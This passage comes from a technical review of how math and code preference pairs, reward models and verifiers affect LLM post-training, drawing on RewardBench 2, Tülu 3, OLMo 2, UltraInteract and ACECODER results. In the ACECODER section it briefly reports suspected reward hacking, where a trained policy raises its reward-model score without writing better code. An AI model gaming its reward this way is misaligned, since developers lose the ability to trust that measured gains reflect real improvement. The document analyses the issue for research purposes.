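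The results differed in training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same policy with 17 of the reward models and measured the average score over nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO, and the version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu, with Tülu's pairs alone or with Skywork's added | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
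| Two built on Tülu, with only Skywork's pairs | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tülu, with deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so results can only be compared within a column. In the first row, benchmark scores vary by almost 19 points, but the PPO results vary by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. The benchmark does identify the very bad reward models in the last row, but above a score of roughly 50, higher scores did not lead to better policies.

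The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and selected the best answers, yet they barely improved the policy. They are still closely related to it, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are different post-trainings of the same pretrained model. The two reward models in the second row shared the policy's lineage but were trained on different prompts from those in the PPO run, and they also did worse. Older benchmarks would not have predicted these results any better. On the first RewardBench, the five reward models in the second and third rows scored between 87.1 and 89.3, higher than all the others.

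The published PPO results are averages over many skills, so they don't show whether a reward model's math score predicts how well a policy trained with it does math. All the runs also started from the same policy. Even so, the results affect how to interpret a gain in a reasoning score. If adding math and code pairs raises the score, the reward model will probably choose better among sampled answers, but it is much less certain that a policy trained on its scores will also improve.

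### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-N selection depends only on which answer scores highest, but training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose three answers, from best to worst, get scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 from one reward model and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 from another. Both models rank the answers perfectly and select the same one. In training, the best answer's advantage over the average score of 0.5 is 0.4 with the first model and 0.01 with the second, so the second model's training signal for that answer is 40 times weaker.

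Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define the reward variance on a prompt as the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's answers and their mean. The time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong but gives one good answer a far higher score than everything else. For best-of-N selection, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

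The theory was tested on chat prompts, with ArmoRM's scores standing in for the true reward. One reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed the scores together, so it had 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.111 after all scores were put on a common scale. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly but had variances from 0.314 to 0.630. The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model. For the first few passes over the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. Accuracy mattered later in training, because the gains from less accurate reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

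This result may not fully apply to math. The theorem assumes exact gradients of the standard objective, whereas GRPO magnifies small gaps in reward. Verifier rewards can also have low variance on very hard and very easy problems, though many developers filter these out. If a policy solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, a reward of 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. When the variance is this low, a less accurate learned score could in principle speed up the start of training.

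Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical answers well and another's hardly at all. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, the best reward model differed between policies, which a single leaderboard cannot capture. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to use PPO to take the top reward model's recipe, including its training pairs, and apply it within their own setup rather than download the model itself.

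## What adding the pairs does to the reward model and to the trained policy

Adding math and code pairs to a reward model's training mixture can change its benchmark accuracy, the answers it selects in best-of-N sampling, and the policy trained on its scores. As the RewardBench 2 results showed, one of these can improve while another gets worse, and few experiments measure all three.

### A bigger mixture and a weaker math policy

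In an early study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did measure all three, using Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. They trained one reward model on 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied prompts with answers that GPT-4 had rated. They trained another on a "Mix" of about 260,000 pairs, which combined UltraFeedback with five more sources, including PRM800K for its math. They trained both at 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, then ran PPO on the same 13-billion-parameter policy with each of the four reward models, using UltraFeedback's prompts. Before PPO, the policy solved 46.0% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

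| Reward model | RewardBench, overall | RewardBench, reasoning | Best-of-16, all tests | Best-of-16, GSM8K | GSM8K after PPO | GSM8K after PPO with added math and code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| 13B, Mix | 79.8 | 78.1 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 74.8 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| 70B, Mix | 73.9 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

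The 13-billion-parameter Mix reward model scored almost 19 points higher on RewardBench and 1.4 points higher in best-of-16 selection, but the policy trained with it scored two points lower on GSM8K. Adding math and code prompts to the PPO run widened that gap to four points. With the 70-billion-parameter reward models, the gap was 6.5 points on the original prompts and 4.5 with the added ones. The Mix policies also scored lower on coding in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

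These GSM8K differences are uncertain. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of half a point, as it would be if the policies were tested on 200 problems instead of the full set of 1,319. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the drop from 53.0 to 51.0 is a difference of four problems. The drop from 58.0 to 51.5 is a difference of 13 problems, which is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from only one training run per reward model.

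Little of the gain on RewardBench comes from math or code either. The smaller Mix model gained 18.8 points, of which the reasoning category accounts for 2.9, safety for 7.5 and ordinary chat for 5.1. In best-of-16 selection, the two smaller reward models had identical results on GSM8K and on both coding tests, which is an odd coincidence. The Mix model's advantage came from other tests, such as general reasoning puzzles and following precise instructions.

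Ivison and colleagues suggest an explanation for one of the drops, the larger Mix model's low reasoning score on RewardBench. That category consists mostly of code, and they suspect noisy data from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where votes determine which answer counts as better. A larger model has more capacity to fit such noise. The same explanation might account for the weaker policies, but they don't apply it to the GSM8K results.

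The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of math and code pairs. PRM800K contributed 6,949 pairs to the Mix, or one in 37. The Mix also added equal shares of StackExchange pairs, human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and chat comparisons from the Nectar collection, plus a small set of human ratings. It was more than four times as large as UltraFeedback alone. Any of these changes could have affected the results, and the math pairs are among the less likely causes because there were so few.

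The results also depend on the PPO prompts. UltraFeedback's prompts are mostly not math problems, so the reward models seldom scored math in the main comparison. A lower GSM8K result could come from how a reward model treats chat answers, for example by rewarding shorter ones with less working. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from GSM8K's own training set, both 70-billion-parameter reward models led to large gains, and the best policy reached 62%. They also tried math prompts from various other datasets and report that three of the four reward models struggled to use them. The exception was the larger Mix model, which had trained on the most math and had the capacity to learn from it, and this is the only result in the study that favors adding the pairs.

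The same paper also reports a simpler comparison, in which the policy was trained with DPO on one dataset at a time. The PRM800K math pairs raised the average of GSM8K and the reasoning puzzles from 47.8 to 49.7 and coding from 45.1 to 46.6, but truthfulness fell by about two points. StackExchange, a far larger dataset with half a million pairs, lowered coding to 39.6. UltraFeedback, which has no special focus on math, raised the GSM8K and puzzle average to 50.9, more than the math pairs did, so a policy can also improve at math from general comparisons.

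### Pairs with known answers

UltraInteract is a much larger collection of math and code pairs, with labels that depend on known answers. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, first released it in April 2024. It has about 113,000 math pairs, 97,000 code pairs and 10,000 logic pairs. A model attempts a problem for up to five turns. After each failed attempt, it receives the error message and a critique from GPT-4 before trying again. Each turn can produce another pair.

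Yuan and colleagues discarded programs with syntax errors so that a reward model couldn't use them as a shortcut. But GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 wrote the correct answers and one of four open models wrote the wrong ones, which left a bigger shortcut, since a reward model could rank most pairs by detecting GPT's style.

Their reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, trained on UltraInteract together with 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 3,000 safety pairs. For the UltraInteract pairs, they added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

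−log σ(r_chosen) − log σ(−r_rejected).

These terms push the score of a correct answer above zero and that of a wrong answer below it. If the correct answer scores 2.0 and the wrong one 0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss is still 0.20, and the new terms add 0.13 and 0.97. Most of the total loss comes from the wrong answer's positive score, even though the ranking is right. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same Bradley-Terry loss, but the new term for the wrong answer would add about 100. The extra terms thus supply the information about correctness that a pair normally leaves out.

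Removing the terms lowered the score on RewardBench's reasoning category from 87.0 to 77.5. When Yuan and colleagues applied the terms to UltraFeedback instead, where the chosen answer may be wrong, the reasoning score fell from 56.5 to 45.6.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the training data and had each reward model pick one of 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The last four columns show how often the picked answer was right.

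| Reward model or method | RewardBench, reasoning | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B, all data | 87.0 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
| Without the safety pairs | 81.7 | 50.6 | 42.9 | 58.7 | 17.5 |
| UltraInteract only | 73.4 | 46.3 | 35.3 | 57.2 | 17.4 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 90.3 | 45.7 | 40.4 | 56.5 | 7.7 |
| Majority vote | – | 40.9 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 16.8 |
| Random pick | – | 39.6 | 30.1 | 40.2 | 8.5 |

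The MATH column gives the best evidence for the pairs. Starling-RM-34B, which trained on general chat comparisons, has the highest benchmark score in the table but picked right answers to competition problems slightly less often than chance. The model trained only on UltraInteract is just over a fifth of the size and scored 17 points lower on the benchmark, but it picked right answers more than twice as often. A preference for GPT's style can't fully explain this, since one Mistral model wrote all 16 answers. However, the model had trained on similar problems, because UltraInteract draws on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. The advantage over a majority vote on MATH was also only about half a point.

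General pairs did not improve selection in math but improved it considerably on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The effect of the safety pairs is harder to explain. Removing 3,000 of them from a mixture of roughly 800,000 lowered the reasoning score by 5.3 points, while three of the four selection results improved. There is no obvious reason safety pairs would help with math, so part of the benchmark score may depend on chance in training or on surface features of the test pairs.

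The table has no row for the full mixture without UltraInteract. The closest substitute is the reward model from the UltraFeedback test above, which scored 56.5 on reasoning, 30.5 points below the full model. That gap exaggerates the effect of UltraInteract, because the UltraFeedback model trained on only one pair per prompt. An older 13-billion-parameter reward model from the UltraFeedback project, also trained without UltraInteract, scored 82.0.

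Yuan and colleagues trained the policy directly on the UltraInteract and UltraFeedback pairs instead of running reinforcement learning with their reward model. DPO lowered the policy's average over twelve tests from 46.5 to 44.5 and its success rate on LeetCode programming problems from 20.0% to 8.3%. KTO, a related method that learns from individual answers marked good or bad, raised the average to 48.8.

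They attribute the difference to DPO rewarding only the gap between the two answers. During DPO, the policy became less likely than the starting model to write the correct solutions, but the loss kept falling because the probability of the wrong solutions fell even more. This may do little harm in conversation, where many answers are acceptable. A math problem has far fewer right answers than wrong ones, so probability taken from a correct solution will often go to a different wrong one. The damage also depended on the data. With a second version of UltraInteract, in which open models wrote the answers, DPO lowered the average score of a policy built on Llama 3 by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.2 for the first version.

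### Math text with no right or wrong answers

A reward model can improve at judging math even from text that has no preference labels. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut math web pages into passages and split each passage in two. For each first half, they used the true second half as the chosen answer and the second halves of the other passages in the batch as the rejected ones. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, and nobody has to check whether the mathematics is right.

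After training on 11 million tokens of this data, a small amount for language model training, a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B gained up to 16.1 points on RewardBench 2's math questions. It also gained 5.4 on safety, 7.4 on the remaining categories, and 7.7 overall. Passages cut mid-sentence from the same stretch of text worked best. Their wrong continuations were on the same subject, so only close reading could rule them out. When Fan and colleagues cut only between sentences, the batches mixed unrelated passages and the math gain shrank to 4.6.

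These gains are peak values reached during training, measured against an untrained reward model, whose scores are close to arbitrary. They don't show that math text works better than general preference pairs. When Fan and colleagues trained the same Llama model on a standard mixture of general pairs, its math score rose by 19.7 points, more than it had with the math text.

They also tried the math text as preparation for the general pairs, which is the closest the study comes to adding math data to a general reward model. With this preparation, the general pairs raised the math score by 21.4 points instead of 19.7, and the safety score by 24.4 instead of 8.1. The extra 1.7 points in math come to only about three questions. The large benefit was in safety, where one wouldn't expect math text to help. The most likely reason is that a model that has only learned to continue text needs some training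 in scoring before it can make good use of preference pairs, and almost any coherent text may provide it. Starting from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which was already trained to answer questions, brought a similar gain in safety.

Fan and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO, using a reward model trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the same kind of math text. They compared this reward model with two Skywork reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs and, as a control, with the Qwen model before any reward training.

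| Source of the reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained reward model | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Math web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

In the control, an untrained reward model raised the smaller policy's MATH score by 13.1 points. The math text added only 2.1 points, for a total gain of 15.2. GRPO magnifies small differences in score, so even arbitrary differences strongly affect the policy, and practice on MATH prompts may be enough to bring out habits it already has, such as finishing its answers in the expected format. Most studies of preference pairs have no such control, so the gains they report over the starting policy may partly reflect the same effect.

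The math text did better than no reward training in all four columns, but by at most 2.1 points. The curated pairs had their clearest advantage on MATH with the 8-billion-parameter policy. The smaller Skywork model beat the larger one in that setting, another sign that a stronger reward model doesn't always train a stronger policy.

### Code pairs against the tests that labeled them

When tests exist, a developer can reward the policy with the test results or with a reward model that has learned from them. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. GPT-4o mini first rewrote existing programming questions and wrote about 20 tests for each. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger coding model wrote a solution to each question, and Zeng and colleagues deleted every test that its solution failed. This left 87,149 questions with an average of 16 tests each.

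For the pairs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 16 programs per question. The chosen program had to pass more than 80% of the tests and beat the rejected one by more than 40 percentage points. The rejected program had to pass at least one test, because programs that pass none often fail over something trivial, such as a missing package. This produced about 300,000 pairs. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, which removes the clue that UltraInteract left in. The chosen program may still contain a bug, since it didn't have to pass every test.

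When reward models were used to select among answers, most of the advantage of one trained on these pairs came from the model it started from, as in RewardBench 2's comparison of mixtures. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 40.9 over a set of coding benchmarks when it gave its single most likely answer. It reached 41.1 when a general Skywork reward model chose among 16 answers, and 47.7 when Zeng and colleagues' reward model did. But the Skywork model had started from Llama, and Zeng and colleagues' from a specialized coding model. When they trained on their pairs from Llama as well, the result was 41.6, half a point above Skywork's. Cleaner labels also helped, since the 47.7 fell to 45.2 without the step that deleted bad tests.

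Zeng and colleagues then trained three policies with a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, has no value model. The reward was either the reward model's score or an all-or-nothing test result. The figures are averages over the same coding benchmarks.

| Starting policy | Before training | Reward model's score | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
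| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, pretrained only | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The reward model did better in one comparison, by 0.6 points, and worse in two, by 3.2 and 0.6 points. With one run per setting, only the 3.2-point drop is large enough to mean much. Zeng and colleagues suspect it came from reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise its score from the reward model without writing better programs.

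The reward model's scores seem to have been reliable on familiar kinds of programs but misleading on others. On HumanEval, which asks for short functions like those in the training questions, training with the reward model raised the pretrained model's score from 61.6 to 83.5, and training with test results raised it to 84.1. On BigCodeBench, where programs have to combine functions from many libraries, training with the reward model lowered the score from 45.8 to 41.9, while training with test results raised it to 48.6.

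The reward model had an advantage because the training questions came from the same collection as its pairs. But its labels came from the same tests it was being compared with, so at best it could add information by distinguishing between programs that received the same all-or-nothing reward. The result is evidence for dropping the learned score where good tests exist, but not for dropping the pairs from a general reward model, since this one scored only code and was used only where tests were available.

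### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

An experiment to measure what the math and code pairs contribute would need two training mixtures that differ only in those pairs. The comparison mixture should replace them with the same number of general pairs, because simply deleting them would also make the mixture smaller. The replacements need screening, since general collections like UltraFeedback contain some math and code. The experiment should vary the source of the labels separately, so that a bad result from noisy labels, such as StackExchange votes, isn't mistaken for a bad result from code pairs in general. The same model should write both answers in each pair.

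Both reward models should start from the same network, and the experiment should be repeated with at least one other starting network, because in Zeng and colleagues' selection results the starting model had a larger effect than the data. The PPO runs should use the same prompts and starting policy, but the weight of the KL penalty should be tuned separately for each reward model. Ivison and colleagues found that the best weight differed between reward models, and they had chosen their weight in pilot runs that included UltraFeedback, which may have favored the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback. An untrained reward model should serve as a control.

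In both runs, a verifier should supply the reward on checkable prompts, and the reward models should score only the other prompts. None of the experiments above did this, but a developer who already has a verifier and is deciding whether to keep the pairs is in this situation. The evaluation would then have to include tasks such as explaining a proof or reviewing code, along with the usual problems that have answers.

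It would also need more test problems and several training runs per mixture. For policies that solve about half the problems, distinguishing a two-point difference from chance takes roughly 5,000 problems, or somewhat fewer if both policies answer the same ones. The repeated runs average out random variation in training. Training time is a serious obstacle. Ivison and colleagues needed about ten hours to train a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but three days on a large cluster for one PPO run with it. Three runs for each of two mixtures would occupy that cluster for 18 days. Scoring the same reward models on a benchmark takes very little time, which is probably why so many studies stop there.

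## Tülu 3's move from a learned reward to a verifier

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has had to decide what to do with math and code pairs when training models for release, and it has published its data, settings and many of its results. In the Tülu 2 experiments of the previous section, a reward model scored every answer during reinforcement learning, including answers to math problems. In Tülu 3, which Lambert and colleagues built on Meta's Llama 3.1 models in 2024, a verifier replaced the reward model. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by DPO on preference pairs and then RLVR. All three stages include math, but RLVR includes no code.

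### The persona pairs and the pairs that stayed

The fine-tuning set has about 939,000 prompts, including about 334,000 on math and 142,000 on code. Ai2 had a language model write many of them. To keep the problems varied, Ai2 gave the model a "persona", a short description of a person such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and had it write a problem to suit. A language model also wrote the solutions, so these problems have no trusted answer key. For some models in the later OLMo 2 family, Ai2 addressed this by keeping a persona math problem only if a majority of five attempts agreed on the answer (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

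Ai2 used GPT-4o as a judge, rather than a verifier, to label the pairs for the DPO stage. Several models answer each prompt, and GPT-4o rates every answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the chosen one. In OLMo 2, which follows the Tülu 3 recipe closely, the rejected answer is picked at random from the rest. Suppose four models answer the prime-number question and three of them get the correct answer, 77. If GPT-4o gives its top rating to one of the correct answers, there is a two-in-three chance that the rejected answer is also correct. The policy then learns something about presentation, or nothing much, from the pair, even though a checker could have distinguished the correct answers from the wrong one.

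Lambert and colleagues also made persona pairs for particular skills and tested what each set added to DPO. The instruction-following pairs helped. Neither the math pairs nor the code pairs improved scores on evaluations of their own skill, and both slightly lowered the average over all evaluations. Ai2 kept only the instruction-following pairs.

This is evidence about DPO, because the test didn't train a reward model on the pairs. Results can differ for reward models. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DPO on math and code pairs made the policy worse, while a reward model trained on the same pairs became much better at picking correct solutions. The policy in Ai2's test had also just been fine-tuned on a very large number of persona math problems, so it may have had little left to learn from more problems of the same kind. The lack of an answer key may also have hurt, since a judge's errors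 on hard problems become errors in the labels.

Even without the persona pairs, a specialized supplement that Ai2 rejected, the DPO data had plenty of math and code. The mix reuses prompts from fine-tuning. In OLMo 2's list of prompt sources, which refers readers to Tülu 3 for their contents, these make up 117,025 of 377,743 prompts, with no breakdown by subject. If Ai2 drew them in proportion to the fine-tuning set, about half, or some 59,000, were on math or code. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 also filtered the chosen answers in the preference data with the filters it used on OLMo 2's later fine-tuning data. These apparently included the majority vote on persona math problems, which would have been pointless if the preference data had no such problems. Real conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, presumably add more code and math questions.

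### The verifier stage

For RLVR, Lambert and colleagues used 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 instruction-following prompts. Each instruction-following prompt includes a constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A correct answer receives a reward of 10 and an incorrect one 0, and the KL penalty described earlier also applies. Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B*, the model card for the smallest version, also lists a reward of −10 for an unfinished answer, such as one that exceeds the 2,048-token limit.

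Ai2 kept the run short, setting it to 100,000 answers in total, or just over three for each of the 29,946 prompts. Half of the prompts were on math and half on following instructions. Tülu 3 left out code, which would have required a set of tests for every prompt and a safe place to run the programs. Its results therefore don't show whether unit tests can replace a learned reward for code.

### Adding a reward model's score to the verdict

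In the first of two ablations involving a reward model, Lambert and colleagues added a general reward model's score to the verified reward. Training became noisier, and the policy did worse on GSM8K than it did with the verifier alone.

This is unsurprising given how advantages are calculated. If the policy already solves a problem nine times out of ten, and a correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one 0, the expected verified reward is 9. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one an advantage of −9. Suppose a learned score is added that averages zero but moves two points up or down with the length and tone of the answer. A terse correct answer gets 10 − 2 = 8, which is below the expected 9, so training makes it less likely even though it is right. A chatty correct answer gets 12, for an advantage of 3, three times what it would get from the verifier alone. The policy already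 solved 84% of GSM8K's test problems when it entered this stage, so the training set probably included many problems that it usually solved.

The reward model in this ablation was trained on UltraFeedback, which contains little math, so its scores for grade-school math solutions probably depended mostly on the writing. A reward model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions might have added less noise, because its scores would agree with the verifier more often, but it would also have added less information. GSM8K is about the hardest setting in which to show that a learned score is useful, because the verifier only compares two numbers and is seldom wrong.

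The ablation supports dropping a general reward model's score where a good verifier exists. But it tested only one simple way to combine that score with the verifier's, and some later combinations outperformed the verifier alone.

### Starting the value model from a reward model

The second ablation varied the starting weights of PPO's value model. Lambert and colleagues got the best results when they initialized it from a general reward model, again one trained on UltraFeedback.

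A value model can be initialized from a reward model because both turn a text into a number. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed reproduction of early work on summarization, gives two reasons for doing so. The policy's first updates are better, and it drifts less during training. But a reward model learns to score only the last token of an answer, so its outputs at earlier tokens are nearly meaningless until PPO has trained them. In the summarization example, the finished answer scores 4.5, while the values at most earlier tokens are negative.

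With a verifier, the mismatch is larger because the value model has to predict whether a half-written solution will end in the right number. Nothing in UltraFeedback directly trains a model to do that. The reward model probably helped because a network trained to judge text in general adapts to the new target faster than one trained only to write it.

The value model can also be much smaller than the policy. Ai2 released a single reward model, with 8 billion parameters, and lists it for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions too. Tülu 3 thus kept a reward model in its recipe after it stopped using that model's scores as the reward, which was enough to show in 2024 that RLVR had not made reward models entirely unnecessary.

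### How much each stage contributed

The model card reports results for all three sizes after each stage. The figures for HumanEval+, the coding test, show how often at least one of ten attempts passed.

| Size | Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B | HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| 70B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
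| 70B | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B | HumanEval+ | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| 405B | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| 405B | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 405B | HumanEval+ | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |

RLVR's first results were modest given how much attention it later received. The smallest model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, or about 44 of the 1,319 test problems, and 1.7 on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model gained nothing on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH. DPO had already produced most of the improvement in both models, including 8.1 of the smallest model's 11.4 points on GSM8K and 10.5 of its 12.2 on MATH. The largest model was an exception, since DPO lowered its MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4.

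The order of the stages favors DPO, so the table doesn't establish that preference pairs improve math more than a verifier does. The first stage can make the easy gains, such as writing out all the steps or finishing in the format that the test expects, and RLVR might have made the same gains had it come first. DPO also trains the policy on answers from other, sometimes stronger models, which RLVR never does. The table doesn't separate the effect of the math pairs from that of the other pairs. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback's general pairs raised their average of GSM8K and reasoning puzzles more than DPO on math pairs did, so part of the gain here may have little to do with math pairs.

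The coding results are mostly flat. The smallest model lost 2.8 points on HumanEval+ during DPO, equivalent to between four and five of the test's 164 problems. Any code comparisons in the mix did not visibly help on this test.

### Tülu 3.1 drops the reward model

Ai2 then repeated the last stage for the 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO in place of PPO. The resulting model's card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B*, describes the change as "no reward model", which is easy to misread because the PPO run hadn't used a reward model to supply the reward either. Switching to GRPO removed the value model, and with it the last reason to train a reward model for this stage.

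According to Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, RLHF commonly trained on one answer per prompt in each batch. PPO needed a value model partly because this left no other answers to compare that one with. Tülu 3.1 sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used their average reward in place of the value model's estimate.

| | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Use of a reward model | Starting weights for the value model | None |
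| Answers in the run | 100,000 | 1,474,560 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| MATH | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 85.5 | 81.2 |

The GRPO run started from the same DPO model and used the same kinds of prompts, so the preference pairs behind it were unchanged. GSM8K rose by 2.4 points and MATH by 4.1, more than twice the PPO stage's gain on MATH. But the new run also sampled almost 15 times as many answers, with a fifth of the KL penalty and a higher learning rate, and Ai2 mentions further tuning alongside the new algorithm. Any of these could account for the gain. The results do show that a developer can drop the reward model here without losing math performance.

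Safety fell by 4.3 points. None of the verifiers rewards a sensible refusal, and a weaker KL penalty lets the policy move further from the DPO model. A learned reward on other prompts might have kept the policy close to that model, but Ai2 didn't test that here.

GRPO also changes the effect of adding a second reward to the verifier's. Ai2's training documentation page *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* gives the example of a group of five answers with rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The advantages are 2.0 for the last answer and −0.5 for the others, and they would be the same if the last answer's reward were 1. So on a problem that no answer solves, a small bonus for correct formatting counts as much as a correct solution would elsewhere. Ai2 found that this made the length of answers to unsolved problems swing widely, because training reinforced very long wrong answers that had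 the right format. Its code now rewards correctness only when the format is also right, and by default adds no separate format bonus. Simply adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward would cause the same problem.

### OLMo 2 used both methods

Ai2 did both the pretraining and post-training of OLMo 2, which comes in four sizes. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, Ai2 trained reward models on the same preference data that it used for DPO, including the reused fine-tuning prompts. It used these reward models only to initialize PPO's value model, while the reward came from the verifier. Ai2 trained the 1- and 32-billion-parameter models with GRPO and no reward model.

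After the first verifier run, the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version. Ai2 then ran the stage two more times, first on GSM8K's training problems alone and then on MATH's. Each run initialized the value model from the reward model.

The table gives scores after fine-tuning, after DPO and after the verifier stage, in that order. Ai2 did not use DeepMind Mathematics, a set of school-style problems, while developing the models.

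| Size | Algorithm | GSM8K | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | GRPO | 52.1 → 59.0 → 68.3 | 13.2 → 14.1 → 20.7 | not listed |
| 7B | PPO | 74.6 → 82.6 → 85.1 | 25.3 → 30.3 → 32.5 | 19.0 → 17.7 → 19.1 |
| 13B | PPO | 76.3 → 82.3 → 87.4 | 29.5 → 35.2 → 39.2 | 27.1 → 25.4 → 26.8 |
| 32B | GRPO | 78.4 → 85.7 → 87.6 | 35.9 → 46.8 → 49.7 | 33.4 → 34.5 → 34.7 |

On GSM8K and MATH, the pattern resembles Tülu 3's. DPO improved the three larger models more than the verifier stage did, while the smallest model gained more from the verifier stage. Scores on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen benchmark in the last column, changed little. From fine-tuning to the finished model, the 7-billion-parameter version gained 10.5 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics, and the 13-billion-parameter version gained 11.1 on GSM8K and lost 0.3 on DeepMind Mathematics. DPO lowered the unseen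 score in both. The largest model improved the most on the unseen problems, but by only 1.3 points. Much of the improvement from the preference and verifier stages seems to be specific to the kinds of problems and answer formats in GSM8K and MATH, and this applies to the preference pairs at least as much as to the verifier.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the last phase of pretraining added several times as many points on GSM8K as DPO and RLVR combined. Ai2 used selected data for this phase, about a fifth of it math, and the model's score rose from 24.1 to 67.5. These scores aren't exactly comparable with those in the table because the test format differs slightly between base and chat models. Still, the size of the gain fits the finding from RewardBench 2 that the starting model matters more than the pairs.

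OLMo 2 is less informative about code. Ai2 did not treat coding as a target skill, left it out of the chat models' evaluations and gave the verifier stage no code prompts. Some code comparisons probably came in with the reused prompts, but there is no measure of their effect.

When Ai2 later reran the last training stage of the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO instead of PPO, the new version did better than the original in Ai2's internal tests. The training documentation attributes the difference mostly to PPO, possibly because the value model was initialized from a general reward model. An outcome reward model, which learns from single answers labeled right or wrong, might have been a better starting point.

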